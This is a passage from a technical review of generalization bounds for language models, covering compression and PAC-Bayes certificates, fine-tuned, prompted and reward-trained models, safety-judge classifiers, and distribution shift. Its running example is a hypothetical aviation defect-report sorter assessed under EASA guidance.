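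With so many more samples, an applicant can use a longer description. For GPT-2 models trained in compressed form, the token-level limit was 10.49 bits with SubLoRA and 7.65 bits with Monarch matrices, a milder method that builds each weight matrix from two matrices made of small blocks. The ordinary pretrained GPT-2 needed no special training. With its weights rounded afterward, it had a limit of 7.61 bits and still wrote fluent text.

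The same approach worked for LLaMA2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, using public versions with about 2 bits per weight.

| Model | Text used for the bound | Limit on log-loss, bits per token | Limit on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | OpenWebText, 9 billion tokens | 7.61 | 74.82% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | OpenWebText | 8.50 | 79.19% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | OpenWebText | 10.47 | 89.50% |
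| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Amber, 1.2 trillion tokens | 4.28 | 47.50% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | Amber | 4.51 | 47.85% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | Amber | 6.39 | 58.26% |

Guessing uniformly over LLaMA2's vocabulary gives a loss of 14.97 bits per token. Within each model family, the bounds get worse as the models grow, even though larger models predict text better, because the model's description grows with the number of parameters while the amount of text stays the same. With α = 10%, the penalty is about 1.2 bits for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 and 3.7 bits for the largest LLaMA2.

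Meta has not disclosed what text it trained LLaMA2 on. The bounds are still valid, because the description includes every bit of the rounded weights and the theorem covers every model the code can describe, however it was trained. But they apply to Amber, a public collection of training text, not to Meta's own data. The versions of LLaMA2 tuned for conversation had looser bounds because the tuning made them worse at predicting ordinary text, though that would not make them worse at sorting maintenance reports.

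Uniform guessing is an easy standard to beat, so Lotfi and colleagues also calculated token-level limits for tables of word statistics. A table of how often one token follows another had a limit of 10.5 bits. This matches the SubLoRA model's 10.49, so that model's certificate shows no more than a table of token pairs would. The ordinary GPT-2's limit of 7.61 bits is clearly better. Longer tables did not match it, because their size grew faster than their accuracy. A table that used the previous four tokens had a limit of 22.4 bits.

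### Which contexts the bound covers

The token-level bound treats every context in the training text as fixed and only the token that follows it as random. If a training report begins "Hydraulic fluid found near the left main", the bound accounts for the possibility that the next word was "wheel" instead of "gear". It doesn't cover a report that begins differently, and almost every new report differs from the training text within a few words.

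Suppose, as an extreme case, that the training text is one continuous log of a billion tokens from a single aircraft. The token-level bound is valid and may be tight, because it counts a billion samples, but it gives no information about other aircraft. A document-level bound would count the log as a single sample, so it would be vacuous.

For LLaMA2 with 7 billion parameters, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the smoothed 2-bit model would have an average log-loss of at most 4.28 bits if someone redrew the next token at every position in the Amber text from the true distribution. The guarantee does not extend to new documents, to the original 16-bit model or to any single kind of text. For top-1 error, an applicant could extend the guarantee to the original model by applying the disagreement method of Bazinet and colleagues to the same text.

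Lotfi and colleagues argue that the fixed contexts matter less than they seem to. Many contexts, especially at the start of a sentence, allow a wide range of next tokens, so a model cannot do well on redrawn tokens just by memorizing the original ones. Memorization can work where the context allows only one continuation, as in the middle of a famous quotation, because redrawing the token gives the same token again. But memorizing takes up bits, so the penalty limits how much of the text a model can handle that way.

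They also estimated the left side of the inequality for GPT-2 models of different sizes and compared it with average scores on other language tasks. The correlation was 97.9% for accuracy and 99.1% for perplexity, a measure based on log-loss. This is modest support, because the comparison had only four models, all from one family in which nearly every score improves with size, and the redrawn tokens came from LLaMA2 rather than human writers.

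Conditioning on known contexts is appropriate in some applications. For example, biologists who design antibodies often start from an existing amino acid sequence and ask a model which changes to make. Lotfi and colleagues trained three small models on antibody sequences and obtained limits of 1.62 to 2.41 bits, compared with 4.86 bits for uniform guessing. The maintenance organization's reports are different because each describes a new event.

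### A calculation for 7 billion parameters

The union bound gave a gap of 5.1% for a network with 7 billion 16-bit weights and 15 trillion training tokens, on the false assumption that the tokens were independent. The martingale argument justifies the same number without that assumption. For a loss of 1 when the model's first guess is wrong and 0 when it is right,

gap ≤ √( 7 billion × 16 × ln 2 / (2 × 15 trillion) ) = 5.1%

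The δ term is too small to matter. If the model mispredicts 45% of its training tokens, its expected error on redrawn tokens is at most 50.1%. Uniform guessing from a vocabulary of 32,000 is wrong 99.997% of the time, so the bound is far from vacuous, even without compressing the model. This is because there is so much training text that the model has only 0.0075 bits of weights per token, far too little to memorize most of the tokens. For log-loss, the same calculation with α = 10% gives a gap of about 0.9 bits per token, plus at most 0.15 bits for smoothing.

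The maintenance organization can learn almost nothing about its sorter from this. A gap of 5.1% allows about 760 billion additional errors across the 15 trillion tokens. Suppose aircraft defect reports make up 15 million of those tokens. Getting all of them wrong would raise the model's average error by at most 0.0001 percentage points.

A bound on log-loss does not help either, even if the training text consists only of defect reports followed by their labels. The model files an urgent report as routine only if it gives "urgent" a probability of at most one half, which means a log-loss of at least 1 bit on the label. The average log-loss on the label, in bits, is therefore at least the error rate. But if a report has 200 tokens, misfiling 1% of reports may add only 0.01 bits per report, or 0.00005 bits per token. The margin of 0.9 bits per token is 18,000 times larger, so we cannot use the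 bound to distinguish a good sorter from one that misfiles everything.

Extending the guarantee to new documents would require much more compression. Counting the same text in documents gave a gap of 161%. To bring the gap back to 5.1%, the model's description would have to fit in 14 megabytes, or 0.016 bits per weight.

### Why the bound can tighten as models grow

Developers usually train larger models on more text, so comparing models on a fixed data set makes the larger ones look worse than they would in practice. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation.

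They also improved the inequality. Azuma's inequality allows for losses that swing across the whole interval at every token, but the losses of a good model vary much less. A 1975 inequality by David Freedman takes the variance into account, but the variance depends on the true distribution of the next token. Finzi and colleagues got around this by comparing each loss with the average loss that the model itself expects, which they can calculate. Their bound is

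true loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap

where C = ( N b ln 2 + ln(k/δ) ) / D

N is the number of parameters, b the number of bits per parameter and D the number of tokens. C is therefore the size of the model's description per training token, plus a tiny term. In that term, k is the number of values tried in calculating Σ, which measures how much the losses vary. √(2C) is the term added for smoothing, and the quantization gap is the increase in training loss from rounding the weights. The left side is the loss of the smoothed and rounded model on redrawn tokens, as in the earlier token-level bound.

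Finzi and colleagues give a typical example with 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000. C is about 1/9, and the four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats. These add up to a gap of 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits, on top of a training loss of around 2 nats. With Azuma's inequality, the complexity penalty alone would be about 3 nats.

They tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models whose training text and intermediate versions are public. They rounded the weights to 4 bits and left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because the rounding failed on it. The bound improved with model size, mainly because larger models fitted the text better, but also because the loss variation and the quantization gap shrank. However, at 4 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, C is the same at every size, and C ln V and √(2C) add up to about 2.0 nats. The bound on the generalization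 gap cannot fall below that unless larger models need fewer bits per parameter.

Finzi and colleagues argue that they do. To estimate how much information a model contains, they imagine a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each piece of the training text with the current model and transmits it, and then both train on that piece. The total length of the transmitted code is the area under the training loss curve. Subtracting the length of the same text encoded with the finished model leaves an estimate of how much information the model learned. For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so C would shrink as models grow. But the theorem requires the length of an actual description of the model, which this estimate does not provide. The estimate was also larger than the size of the 4-bit weights for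 the models tested, and the researchers expect it to become smaller only at 20 to 30 billion parameters.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a valid code. A student model generates candidate batches of training text from a known random seed. A teacher, usually a similar model training on real text, selects one so that the selected batch is a random sample from the teacher's own distribution. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats. Anyone with the student's starting point, the seed and the list of selections can rebuild the finished student without the teacher. Each selection takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher and the student, so the code grows only where they disagree, and its length does not depend directly on the number of parameters.

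For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter, and less for larger models. At 1 bit, C ln V and √(2C) add up to about 0.64 nats instead of 2.0. Qiu and colleagues trained models with up to a billion parameters and found that the bound tightened with size. It was also tighter than the bound for an idealized 4-bit version of each model, which they assumed had lost no accuracy. For example, for models that predict text one character at a time, trained on a fixed 2 billion characters, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as model size rose from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Uniform guessing among the 96 characters gives a loss of 4.56 nats.

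This is the best evidence so far that a bound can improve with scale, but the method has practical drawbacks. The certificate covers the student, not the teacher. An applicant cannot calculate the bound from finished weights, because the code describes the training process. If the teacher has to be trained too, the calculation takes about 2.3 times the computation of an ordinary training run. Producing the actual code would take far longer, so Qiu and colleagues prove that a short code exists and calculate its length without writing it out, which is enough for the theorem. Because they rely on the theorem of Finzi and colleagues, the guarantee still covers only redrawn tokens in the training contexts.

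### The Sparse Semantic Dimension certificate

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) measures complexity from a model's internal activity instead of compressing its weights. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites this activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. If P of the m dictionary features appear in a sample of text, the complexity measure is P ln(em/P).

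Their certificate covers the original, frozen weights of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. It bounds the smoothed log-loss on sequences of 32 tokens with α = 50%, which means each prediction is an equal mix of the model's prediction and uniform guessing. With 70,000 test sequences, the bound was 14.84 bits for GPT-2, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing, and 13.60 bits for Gemma, compared with 17.97.

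The models were frozen before testing, so an ordinary test-set bound also applies, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that it would be tighter. By their figures, Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of less than 8 bits for GPT-2 and about 7 bits for Gemma. They defend the looser bound by arguing that it explains generalization through the model's internal features, whereas a test treats the model as a black box.

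That explanation has little support. Nearly all the features were active (24,399 of 24,576 for GPT-2). The complexity term is meant to count the ways of choosing the active features, but P ln(em/P) is a poor approximation when P is close to m. If every feature is active, there is only one choice and the penalty should be zero, yet the formula gives its largest value. An exact count for GPT-2 would reduce the complexity penalty from about 7 bits to 1.4, and the limit to about 9.3. Most of the penalty therefore comes from the approximation, not the model's structure.

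### New documents and frontier models

Two theoretical papers from 2026 handle dependence in text by assuming a model of how the text is generated. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) prove a bound that covers new documents. They assume that the probability of the next token depends on the last few tokens, both through rules common to all documents and through a hidden context drawn separately for each document, such as "friends in a bar." The transformer has to learn the common rules from many documents and infer the hidden context of each new document from its text. But Kong and colleagues acknowledge that real text violates one of their assumptions, because most tokens have a negligible chance of coming next and their model cannot produce such extreme differences in probability. Their result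 helps explain how transformers learn, but an applicant could not use it to certify one.

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) assumes that each token depends only on a fixed number of previous tokens, ρ. One of its bounds includes a factor of ρ + 1, which would be very large for a model with a context of thousands of tokens. A refined version removes that factor. These bounds limit the expected gap, averaged over possible training sets, whereas EASA's formula requires a limit that holds with a stated confidence.

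No bound of either kind appears to exist for a current frontier model. The largest model in these studies is the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 from 2023. To calculate a token-level bound, an outsider needs the size of the model's description in bits, the probabilities the model assigns to actual next tokens, and a large body of text from the distribution of interest. Companies that keep their models closed usually disclose neither the weights nor the number of parameters. For open-weight models, the outsider seldom has the training text and has to use a public collection such as Amber, which Lotfi and colleagues used. SubLoRA and requential coding also require control of the training.

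The developer of a closed model could calculate the bound fairly easily, because it has the weight files, the training text and the training loss, and the formula takes one line. Outsiders could not check the result without the same access, and the bound would still cover only next-token prediction. The maintenance organization would learn more about its sorter by testing it on a set of its own reports.

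## Bounds for fine-tuned, prompted and reward-trained models

The maintenance organization modified a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model. Since the decoder can contain the pretrained model, a compression bound only has to count the bits needed to describe the modifications.

These bounds also apply to a more useful quantity than next-token loss. A bound for the fine-tuned sorter can put an upper limit directly on the share of urgent reports it misfiles, which is the number the safety engineers need.

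### Charging only for the change

Fine-tuning does not automatically make the description short. If the organization adjusts every weight, describing the change takes as many bits as describing the model. With 20,000 urgent reports for training, the Occam bound is non-vacuous only if the change can be described in about 57,700 bits, or 7 kilobytes. An ordinary LoRA adapter is much larger. The smallest adapters that Lamb and colleagues trained on their largest data set took about 800,000 bits, which would give a margin of 372 percentage points here.

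TinyLoRA, a method published in 2026, makes much shorter adapters possible. It changes a weight matrix W₀ as follows:

W = W₀ + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W₀ and describe the directions in which it stretches its input most. The matrices P are random and fixed, as in a random subspace. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, of which there may be as few as one per matrix, or even one per layer.

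Theorists have also studied how the gap depends on an adapter's rank, r. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) proves that with N examples the gap is at most of the order √(r/N), ignoring logarithmic factors, and that for some data it reaches that order. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) obtains a faster rate by assuming that the best possible adapter has low rank and that the true error curves upward in every direction around it. These results may help engineers choose a rank, but they give only rates, so an applicant could not use them to calculate a limit for one trained adapter.

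### What the pretrained model may have seen

The bound is valid only if the pretrained model did not learn from the sample used to compute it. Suppose the pretraining text included the organization's 20,000 urgent reports with their labels, and the model memorized them. It would then sort all of them correctly without an adapter. With a description of zero bits and no errors, the kl version of the Occam bound gives a limit of 0.015%, but the model's error on new reports could be anything. To make the calculation valid, the applicant would have to count the bits needed to describe the pretrained weights too, which would make the bound vacuous.

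The condition also fails if the model was trained on the reports without their labels. It may handle those texts better than new ones, so its score on them no longer shows how well it would do on other reports.

Lamb and colleagues explain that the pretrained model must be independent of the sample, but not of the distribution the sample was drawn from. The model can therefore contain general knowledge of aircraft defects. A short adapter can be enough because the model already has most of the ability, and the bound measures only what the adapter adds.

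The condition is hard to check for public data. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that its bounds could be invalid for this reason. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and OpenAI has not disclosed CLIP's training data. The maintenance organization is in a better position if its reports have never left its systems. It can also train on reports of doubtful origin, as long as it excludes them from both the observed error and the number of cases in the formula.

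### Prompts as hypotheses

An applicant can adapt a model without touching its weights, by writing instructions for it. The hypothesis is then a short text. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so it can serve as the prior, and a prompt costs

bits = Σ log₂( 1 / probability of each token, given the tokens before it )

The bound's penalty is smaller for natural wording than for strange wording. Akinwande and colleagues introduced this approach for image classifiers built on CLIP. Each category has its own prompt, such as "This is a dog", and the classifier picks the category whose prompt best matches the image. To imitate excessive prompt engineering, they ran a search that kept adding whichever token most reduced the training error. They then calculated the penalty for the resulting prompts with LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta.

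| Data set | Source of prompts | Test error | Limit if all token sequences cost the same | Limit with LLaMA-7B as prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Search | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Search | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| OfficeHome | Search | 11.5% | 60.1% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet | Written by hand | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

The best compression bound on ImageNet error with a prior fixed in advance had been about 93%. The improvement comes from leaving CLIP's own training out of the calculation, so these bounds do not explain why CLIP works, but they help explain why people can tune prompts on a data set without overfitting much. When the researchers replaced some of the training labels with random ones, accuracy fell on the training data as well as the test data, because short prompts could not fit the random labels.

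A classifier with a tighter bound can have a higher test error. With 20 images per category of CIFAR-10, the prompts found by search had a test error of 13.8% and a bound of 63.4%. A linear classifier on CLIP's features had a test error of 3.8% but a bound of 259%.

Many prompt writers have only a few hundred labeled examples. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried to tighten the bound for this situation by giving the language model a description of the task before it calculated the prompt's probability. They optimized prompts that told Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech. The lowest bound on the error was 46.8% at 90% confidence, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2%. Without the task description, the lowest bound was 88.2%. A bound of 46.8% is barely below the 50% error of a coin flip, and the researchers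 agree that it is probably too high to be useful.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the dependence on length is unavoidable. Good performance on the examples reliably carries over to new cases only if the examples outnumber the tokens in the prompt, ignoring smaller terms. Yu and colleagues call this the first generalization result for prompting, apparently overlooking the 2023 work.

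Suppose the sorter's engineers refine a 60-token instruction by trying versions on the 20,000 urgent reports. If the language model encodes the prompt at 3 bits per token, the prompt takes 180 bits and the Occam margin is 5.7 percentage points. If every token in a vocabulary of 32,000 had the same code length, the prompt would take about 900 bits and the margin would be 12.5 points. An instruction written before the engineers saw any of the reports would add no bits to the bound, and all 20,000 reports would serve as a test set.

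### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes answers to questions, a program checks them, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. For mathematics problems the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for programming problems it runs tests. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for billion-parameter models trained this way.

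The bound had to account for the randomness of the answers. A language model samples each token from its own probabilities, so it may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The bound therefore applies to the average reward over both questions and answers. But the usual argument compares all adapters on the same sample, and here the distribution of answers changes with every adapter.

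Zhu and colleagues solved this with a known method called *Gumbel-max*. The computer adds a separate random number to the score of every possible token and picks the token with the highest total, instead of drawing a token directly. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, each token has exactly the same probability of being picked as before. The random numbers do not depend on the adapter, so we can treat them as part of the data. Once the question and the random numbers are fixed, each adapter gives only one answer.

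For a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the resulting bound is

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√k) · √( (b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

Here m is the number of training questions, k the number of sampled answers per question, and b the length of the adapter in bits. The term 2 ln b accounts for marking where the description ends. With k = 64, sampling the answers increases the margin by only an eighth.

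The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues first trained a "teacher" with an ordinary LoRA adapter, which was far too large for a useful bound. They then trained a "student" with a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate it. The student wrote answers and the teacher scored every token, which gave the student much more feedback than a single reward per answer would have. Of the two adapters, only the student's size affects the bound.

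The student's adapter had 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total. The researchers rounded each number to one of five values and gave common values shorter codes. The table shows the adapter sizes and the margins from the formula at δ = 5%. Each margin includes 2.2 points because the researchers measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 questions instead of the full set.

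| Task | Training questions | Adapter size | Margin below measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Writing database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy, depending on the task, so the improvement from training did not come only from memorizing the training questions. Part of it may still be superficial, because the checking program for the general-knowledge and database tasks rejected right answers that lacked the required formatting, and a model can gain many points by learning the format.

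Both compression steps improved the bounds. Training a TinyLoRA adapter directly on rewards, without a teacher, lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15 points on average. Ordinary LoRA gave vacuous bounds for the 4-billion-parameter model even at the lowest rank.

Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether Qwen3.5-4B had already seen the training questions. Many of the questions came from public collections available before the model's release in February 2026, so the condition on pretraining data may well fail. Holding back 4,096 of the mathematics questions, less than 1% of them, for a simple test would also have given a tighter margin, about 1.9 points instead of 10.9.

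The guarantee covers average accuracy on questions like those in training. A guaranteed accuracy of 80% could mean that the model gets each question right four times out of five, or that it always fails on a fifth of them. The guarantee can also cover several steps of interaction. In the database task, the model could query the database for up to five turns before answering, and the theorem still applied because the same query always returns the same result. The theorem does not cover live tools that change over time.

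### Language models as judges

Companies use language models as *judges* that decide whether another model's output is safe to show. Such a judge is similar to the invented sorter because it reads a text and assigns one of two labels. In November 2026, Lamb and colleagues calculated certificates for five such models from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They adapted each model to four sets of labeled examples and used the Catoni form of the PAC-Bayes bound, with the length of the compressed adapter as the penalty.

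Their adapters are even shorter than those for the reward-trained models. All the matrices in a layer share the same trained numbers, so a model with 32 layers may need only 32 numbers. At 2 bits each, these take 64 bits. Converting the rounded values back requires a 16-bit scale, and storing one for every layer would add 512 bits. The researchers used one scale for the whole network, which reduced the total from 576 bits to 80, not counting a few small extras such as the random seed.

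The next table gives the range across the five models. The errors are shares of all examples that the judge labeled wrongly.

| Data set | Training examples | Test error, ordinary LoRA | Test error, short adapter | 95% limit, short adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
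| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On the largest data set, the bounds were within about two points of the test error. The length of the adapter predicted the tightness of the bound much better than the number of parameters in the judge, which hardly mattered. Ordinary LoRA gave a vacuous bound in every case, even with 300,000 examples.

But the short adapters also made more mistakes. On Egida, the smallest Qwen3Guard had a test error of 8.7% with ordinary LoRA and 16.8% with the short adapter, for which the training-data bound on error was 36.7%. Although the test set had only 196 examples, it gives the ordinary version an exact 95% upper limit of about 15%, even after correcting for having chosen the best of several settings. An applicant who insisted on a training-data bound would therefore deploy a less accurate judge with a weaker guarantee.

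Lamb and colleagues made their own comparison of the training-data bound with a bound computed from held-out data. On the two smallest data sets, the training-data bound was tighter until they held back around 10% of the examples, which on Egida means labels for about 80 reports. On Aegis, the held-out bound was tighter with only 1% held back, and on BeaverTails the two bounds stayed within 3 points of each other.

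Under the best certificate for BeaverTails, the adapted 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard misjudges at most 16.9% of cases from the same distribution, with 95% confidence over the draw of the training examples. The same distribution means the same mix of user prompts, answered by the same model with the same settings. For BeaverTails that model was Alpaca-7B, so the certificate does not cover how well Qwen3Guard judges the outputs of any other chatbot. The distribution can include hostile prompts, and Egida consists of attempts to get around safety training, but an attacker who invents a new method changes the distribution.

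The certificate also averages over safe and unsafe cases. If one case in ten is unsafe, a judge that approves everything is wrong only 10% of the time, so an error limit of 16.9% would not show that a judge catches any unsafe cases. A safety engineer would need a separate bound on the unsafe cases, as in the sorter example. The judge's mistakes also matter when developers use the judge to measure another model's error on free text.

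### The sorter with 20,000 training reports

Suppose the organization has 20,000 urgent reports that the pretrained model has never seen, and engineers train an adapter on all of them. If the adapter takes 10,000 bits, somewhat more than the largest one for the reward-trained models, the Occam margin is

√( (10,000 × ln 2 + ln 20) / 40,000 ) = 41.6 percentage points

With a 500-bit adapter, the margin is 9.3 points. These figures require 20,000 urgent reports. If just one in fifty of the 20,000 were urgent, only 400 would count, and the margin for 500 bits would be 66 points.

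The table compares these margins with those from test sets. The last column assumes the sorter misses 0.2% of the reports in each sample. It uses the kl version of the Occam bound for training data and the exact binomial limit for test data.

| Evidence | Hoeffding margin | 95% limit on missed urgent reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000-bit adapter, 20,000 training reports | 41.6 points | 30% |
| 500-bit adapter, 20,000 training reports | 9.3 points | 2.4% |
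| Test on 2,000 of the 20,000, held back from training | 2.7 points | 0.46% |
| Test on 10,000 new reports | 1.2 points | 0.29% |

There is a simple way to see how much a training-data bound is worth. Its formula gives the same margin as a test on

n · ln(1/δ) / ( b ln 2 + ln(1/δ) )

fresh reports, where n is the number of training reports and b the length of the adapter. For the 500-bit adapter, this is 171 reports. For the 10,000-bit adapter, it is 9. An applicant who can spare more than that for testing will get a smaller margin from the test.

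The same holds when labels are scarce. Even for an 80-bit adapter, the bound is only as tight as one from a held-out test on about 5% of the reports. An adapter that short can learn so little from its data that training it on the other 95%, instead of on all the reports, is unlikely to make it much worse.

A better reason to use the training-data bound is that it holds for every adapter at once, so engineers can read the missed reports, correct the training and start again as often as they like without invalidating it. Doing the same with a test set would make its results unreliable. If they have already done so and new urgent reports will take a year to arrive, the organization can add the old test set to its training data and calculate a bound from the combined data. The bound must use a code that the engineers fixed before they saw any of those reports.

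The bound can also serve as the advance commitment under LM-04. In this case the commitment is a margin of 9.3 points for at most 500 bits and 20,000 urgent reports, and a modest test set can verify it under LM-14. The safety assessment should usually use the limit from the test, because it is lower and does not require the organization to deploy a heavily compressed adapter. Either limit applies only to the sorter as the engineers evaluated it, including its prompt, and to urgent reports from the same stream as the sample.

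## From test data to the operating domain

The 0.29% limit on the sorter's error applies only to urgent reports from the same distribution as the 10,000 test reports, but the safety assessment concerns next year's reports. Every bound so far has this limitation. Extending a bound to operation requires an assumption about how the operating distribution differs from the test distribution.

The Concept Paper leaves the same gap. EASA suggests estimating failure probabilities in operation from the out-of-sample error. But it defines generalization as good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data, and says that data collected at a different time are "likely to be out of distribution". Operation always comes after the training data are collected, so by EASA's wording a generalization bound will often not cover it.

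Collecting a larger test set can widen the gap between the test data and the operating domain. If the organization receives 10,000 reports a month, of which 200 are urgent, it needs more than four years to collect 10,000 urgent reports. The test then measures an average over a period in which fleets, staff and reporting habits change. EASA wants applicants to show that their data suit the period of intended use, which favors recent reports. If the organization tested only on the latest year's 2,400 urgent reports and the sorter missed 5, the exact limit would be 0.44%. This is looser than 0.29% but probably more relevant to next year.

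### Bounds that allow for a shift

The simplest correction for distribution shift uses the *total variation distance*. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of cases. For any loss between 0 and 1,

error in operation ≤ error on the test distribution + total variation distance

The reports that the sorter misses are one such set, so their probability cannot rise by more than the distance. If the distance is 0.01, the limit of 0.29% becomes about 1.3%. A distance of 0.01 could arise if 1% of next year's urgent reports concerned a newly acquired aircraft type and nothing else changed. The bound allows for the sorter missing all of those reports.

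An applicant can instead limit the *density ratio*, which is how many times more common a kind of report is in operation than in the test distribution. If the ratio never exceeds B,

error in operation ≤ B × error on the test distribution

If no kind of report is more than three times as common in operation as in the test data, the limit becomes 0.87%. This assumption permits large changes, with a total variation distance of up to 0.67, but it excludes any kind of report that could not occur in the test data, because the ratio of its frequency in operation to its frequency in testing would be infinite. The applicant can combine the two corrections. If the ratio stays below 3 except for new kinds of report that make up 0.1% of those in operation, the limit is 3 × 0.29% + 0.1%, or 0.97%.

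The ratio has to hold for every possible group of reports, including the group the sorter misses. Showing that hydraulic reports are at most three times as common as before is not enough if mechanics now describe hydraulic faults differently.

*Importance weighting* uses more detailed knowledge of the shift. Engineers multiply each test loss by the density ratio for that report. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 test reports concern turboprops, and these include 10 of the 20 misses. The organization then buys more turboprops, so turboprops will account for 30% of urgent reports. Each turboprop report gets a weight of 3 and every other report a weight of 0.78, which raises the estimated error from 0.2% to 0.38%. Combining exact limits for the two groups, each at δ = 2.5%, gives a limit of 0.69%. The calculation assumes only the mix of aircraft changes.

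Some applicants may have no specific shift in mind. They can calculate the worst error over a whole neighborhood of distributions, an approach known as *distributionally robust optimization* when engineers also use it in training. If the neighborhood contains every distribution within a KL divergence of ρ from the test distribution, the worst error satisfies

kl(error in operation, error on the test distribution) ≤ ρ

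This is the same kl function as in the PAC-Bayes bounds. The table shows how three assumptions change the limits for 0, 20 and 1,000 misses in 10,000 test reports.

| Limit on the test distribution | Total variation distance of 0.01 | Density ratio of at most 3 | KL divergence of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 1.03% | 0.09% | 0.5% |
| 0.29% | 1.29% | 0.87% | 1.3% |
| 10.5% | 11.5% | 31.5% | 15.1% |

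For a rare failure, a limit on the ratio is much more useful than a limit on the distance. If the distance is 0.01, reducing the test limit from 0.29% to 0.03% hardly improves the result, so a larger test set would not be worth the effort.

The test data cannot establish the size of the neighborhood, but an applicant can work backward from the safety requirement. If the safety assessment allows 1% of urgent reports to be missed, a limit of 0.29% leaves room for a total variation distance of 0.0071 or a density ratio of 3.4. EASA already expects applicants to add margins to performance requirements to allow for the generalization gap, and applicants could include an allowance for shift in those margins. Reviewers could then discuss whether a ratio of 3.4 is plausible for this fleet.

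### Comparing unlabeled data

The organization will have plenty of unlabeled reports from operation, so it would help if these could show how far the distribution has moved. In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that uses them:

error in operation ≤ error on the test distribution + ½d + λ

The term ½d is the largest amount by which the rate of disagreement between any two models in the hypothesis class can change from one distribution to the other. Estimating it requires no labels. The term λ is the lowest sum of errors on the two distributions that any single model in the class can achieve.

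Both terms are a problem for the sorter. The class of models with 7 billion parameters is so rich that it probably contains two that agree on every test report and disagree on every report from operation. The estimate of ½d is then 100%, and the bound is vacuous. A smaller class would help, but it would have to include the sorter.

Nobody can estimate λ without labels from operation. Suppose engineers have always treated hairline cracks in a certain bracket as routine, and the manufacturer then warns that they are urgent. Mechanics write the same reports as before, so no comparison of texts can detect the change. If these reports now make up 2% of urgent reports, a sorter trained on the old labels will probably miss nearly all of them. λ accounts for this, because no model can give the same report both labels. But an applicant with enough labels from operation to estimate λ could use them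 to test the sorter directly.

Even the shift in the inputs alone is hard to measure for text and images. Two batches of 10,000 reports from the same distribution will have almost no texts in common, so directly comparing their frequencies gives a distance near 1. Engineers therefore compare summaries, such as report length or image brightness, or the numerical representations that a neural network produces. Because summarizing can remove differences between distributions but not add any, the distance between summaries is only a lower limit on the distance between the full distributions, whereas a generalization bound needs an upper limit.

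The same is true of a classifier trained to tell old reports from new ones. If it is right 52% of the time on an equal mix of fresh reports, the total variation distance is at least 0.04, far larger than the sorter's 0.29%. If it does no better than guessing, a better classifier might still find a difference.

Distances based on small changes to each input can also be a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Replacing "crack found" with "no crack found" adds one word but reverses the meaning, and a mechanic can rewrite a whole report without changing whether it is urgent.

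### Measured shifts

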